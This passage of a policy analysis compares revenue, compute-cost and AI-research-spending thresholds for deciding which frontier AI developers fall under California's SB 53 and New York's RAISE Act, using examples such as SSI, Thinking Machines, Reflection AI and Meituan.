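### Regulating companies rather than models

Some critics of model-based rules think lawmakers were right to focus on the company. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argued that developers change their models almost weekly, so a law built around "the model" may soon be out of date. The company is a more stable subject to regulate. A regulator can also examine the company's security, research practices and internal use of AI, including unreleased models.

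Ball and Ramakrishnan developed this argument in more detail, using the example of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. It improved mainly through reinforcement learning and by using more computing while it answered questions. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations in training. A test of training compute can therefore miss a frontier model.

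They also expect training compute to become harder to define. Developers restart failed runs from an earlier point, generate synthetic data with other models, and may one day let models keep learning after release. Each practice makes it unclear which compute counts. If states count it differently, the same model could be covered in one state but not another, and companies would have a reason to arrange their training around the rules.

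They propose basing coverage on a company's annual spending on AI research or computing. They compare this with financial services and insurance, where governments often regulate the firm because its products change quickly. Some dangers also come from the firm as a whole, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or someone stealing a valuable research method.

This argument supports regulating companies but does not support selecting them by revenue. It also differs from SB 53 and the RAISE Act, under which a company's size matters only once it has trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold. A company could spend $3 billion a year on AI research, produce several powerful models below 10^26 operations and have no duties under either law. Replacing revenue with research spending would not cover such a company unless lawmakers also changed the computing threshold.

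The proposal is compatible with much of the working group's advice. The group cautioned against company measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, and spending on AI research, unlike total revenue, takes them into account. But a spending test would not resolve the group's concern about small, efficient developers, because it would miss a lab that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

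### Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI

Three well-known American labs have raised large sums before earning much revenue. None of them publishes its accounts, and there appears to be no public evidence that any of them has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so they may not be frontier developers.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has the least obvious source of revenue. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 and said its first product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. It raised $1 billion that September and reportedly another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever argued that the gap between SSI and its larger rivals in computing power for research was smaller than their budgets suggested, because the rivals use much of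 their computing power to serve customers.

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a $12 billion valuation. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers fine-tune models that other developers have released. Tinker gives the company a source of revenue but is not evidence that it has trained a frontier model of its own. In March 2026, the company announced a partnership with Nvidia to deploy at least one gigawatt of computing systems, which would be enough for training runs well above the compute threshold.

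Reflection AI, a company founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, raised $2 billion in October 2025 at an $8 billion valuation, in a round led by Nvidia. The company said it planned to train frontier models and let others download them. If it does, its models could spread much faster than its revenue grows.

Later investments may have changed these totals. At the $139 million per training run estimated above, $2 billion would pay for about 14 runs and $3 billion for about 21, if a lab spent the money on nothing else. The labs could clearly afford to train a frontier model, but that does not prove that they have trained one.

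If one of these labs began such a run, the basic duties would apply to it immediately, but its valuation would not trigger any of the heavier ones.

A spending test might not cover these labs either, depending on where the threshold is set. If SSI spent its reported $3 billion evenly over five years, it would spend $600 million a year, which is below the $1 billion in Anthropic's example. A $200 million threshold would be more likely to include it.

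### A large company with a small AI unit

A conglomerate's sales in other industries count toward the revenue test even if its AI unit earns nothing. Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, had about $47 billion in revenue in 2024. In 2025 it released LongCat-Flash, a language model that uses about 27 billion parameters for each token and was trained on more than 20 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, training took 3.2 × 10^24 operations, about 3 percent of the compute threshold.

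Meituan's revenue matters only if the company trains a much larger model. Both laws therefore avoid most of the working group's concern about established companies that are only experimenting with AI.

If Meituan did cross the computing threshold, its duties would concern its frontier models, not its delivery business. It could afford to assess those models, and having a delivery business would not make them safer. The duties may still seem disproportionate for a company that trains one model for a limited internal purpose. Such a company could write a shorter framework than a specialist lab's, but the framework would have to cover the same ten subjects.

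### One lab and one retailer under four tests

Two imaginary companies illustrate the effect of each test. The first is an AI lab with $20 million in annual revenue. It spends $2 billion a year on computing for research and training, including $300 million to train a frontier model. The second is a retailer with $10 billion in annual revenue that trains one frontier model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. At the prices used above, that training run costs about $167 million, and the retailer spends $250 million on AI research in total. Neither company has affiliates or makes any other large investment in AI.

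| Test | AI lab | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million, as in both current laws | Not large: $20 million | Large: $10 billion |
| More than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, as in New York's June 2025 bill | Covered: $300 million | Covered: $167 million |
| More than $1 billion a year on AI research | Covered: at least $2 billion | Not covered: $250 million |
| Revenue above $100 million, or research or capital spending above $1 billion, as in Anthropic's examples | Covered by its spending | Covered by its revenue |

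The revenue test and the research-spending test give opposite results for both companies. The research-spending test better matches most people's idea of a leading AI developer, because the lab spends eight times as much on AI research as the retailer. But it leaves out the retailer, which has trained a frontier model and could easily pay for the heavier duties.

The computing-cost test covers both, but it covers the retailer only if chip prices are high enough. At $1 an hour, the retailer's training run would cost about $83 million and fall below the threshold, even though the model would be the same.

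A test that developers can meet through either revenue or spending works better than a test of either alone. It would still cover every company that the present test covers, and it would add labs with large budgets and few sales. It would also make the law more complicated, because more companies would have to make a second calculation.

### The difficulties with a spending test

A research-spending test would create its own disputes. Public companies usually report their total research spending, but not how much went to AI. A carmaker might have to decide whether software for self-driving cars counted, and a lab might try to classify some research as product development.

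Capital spending is harder to use alone because a lab that buys $1.2 billion of chips has made a capital investment, while one that rents the same chips may record only an operating expense. Anthropic's examples reduce this problem by also including research spending, which would normally cover the rent for chips used in research.

A spending test could also discourage safety work. If a lab had spent $990 million on research and wanted to hire a safety team for $20 million, the new team would put it over a $1 billion threshold. Lawmakers could exclude safety research from the total, but the lab and the state would then have to agree on what counted as safety research.

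Lawmakers could also count money raised from investors. This would identify a rich lab before it spent anything, and outsiders could sometimes check the figure because Form D notices include the amount of shares sold. But a fundraising test would miss a company that pays for AI from its own profits, so here too the law would have to keep the revenue test and cover developers that met either one.

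### California's yearly review

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have made the test easier to change because it allowed the Attorney General to update the definition of a large developer by regulation every year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected that the updates could include thresholds based on capabilities or financial resources. The Attorney General could not have added less well-resourced developers, or those far behind the frontier, without new legislation. But a lab with $3 billion in the bank is well resourced, so the Attorney General could probably have covered it.

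The September amendments instead require the California Department of Technology to recommend changes. The legislature asked the department to keep the definition of a large frontier developer focused on "well-resourced" companies, which is a good reason to consider labs with large funds and little revenue. The department could recommend an alternative test based on spending or funding, though it would have to weigh how easily companies could apply the test and outsiders could check it.

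The review is a small project by government standards. The Assembly's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), repeated an estimate that it might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, depending on staffing.

The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have published them. California released recommendations for further safety legislation in November, but these appear to be separate. If the department proposes a new test and the legislature passes it in 2027, the change would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2028.

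A change to California's definition would not alter New York's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills and international rules up to June 2026, found that states still disagreed on important definitions and on which developers to cover. Illinois's SB 315 also targets frontier developers, and a company should check its status under that measure's wording rather than assume the answer from California or New York applies.
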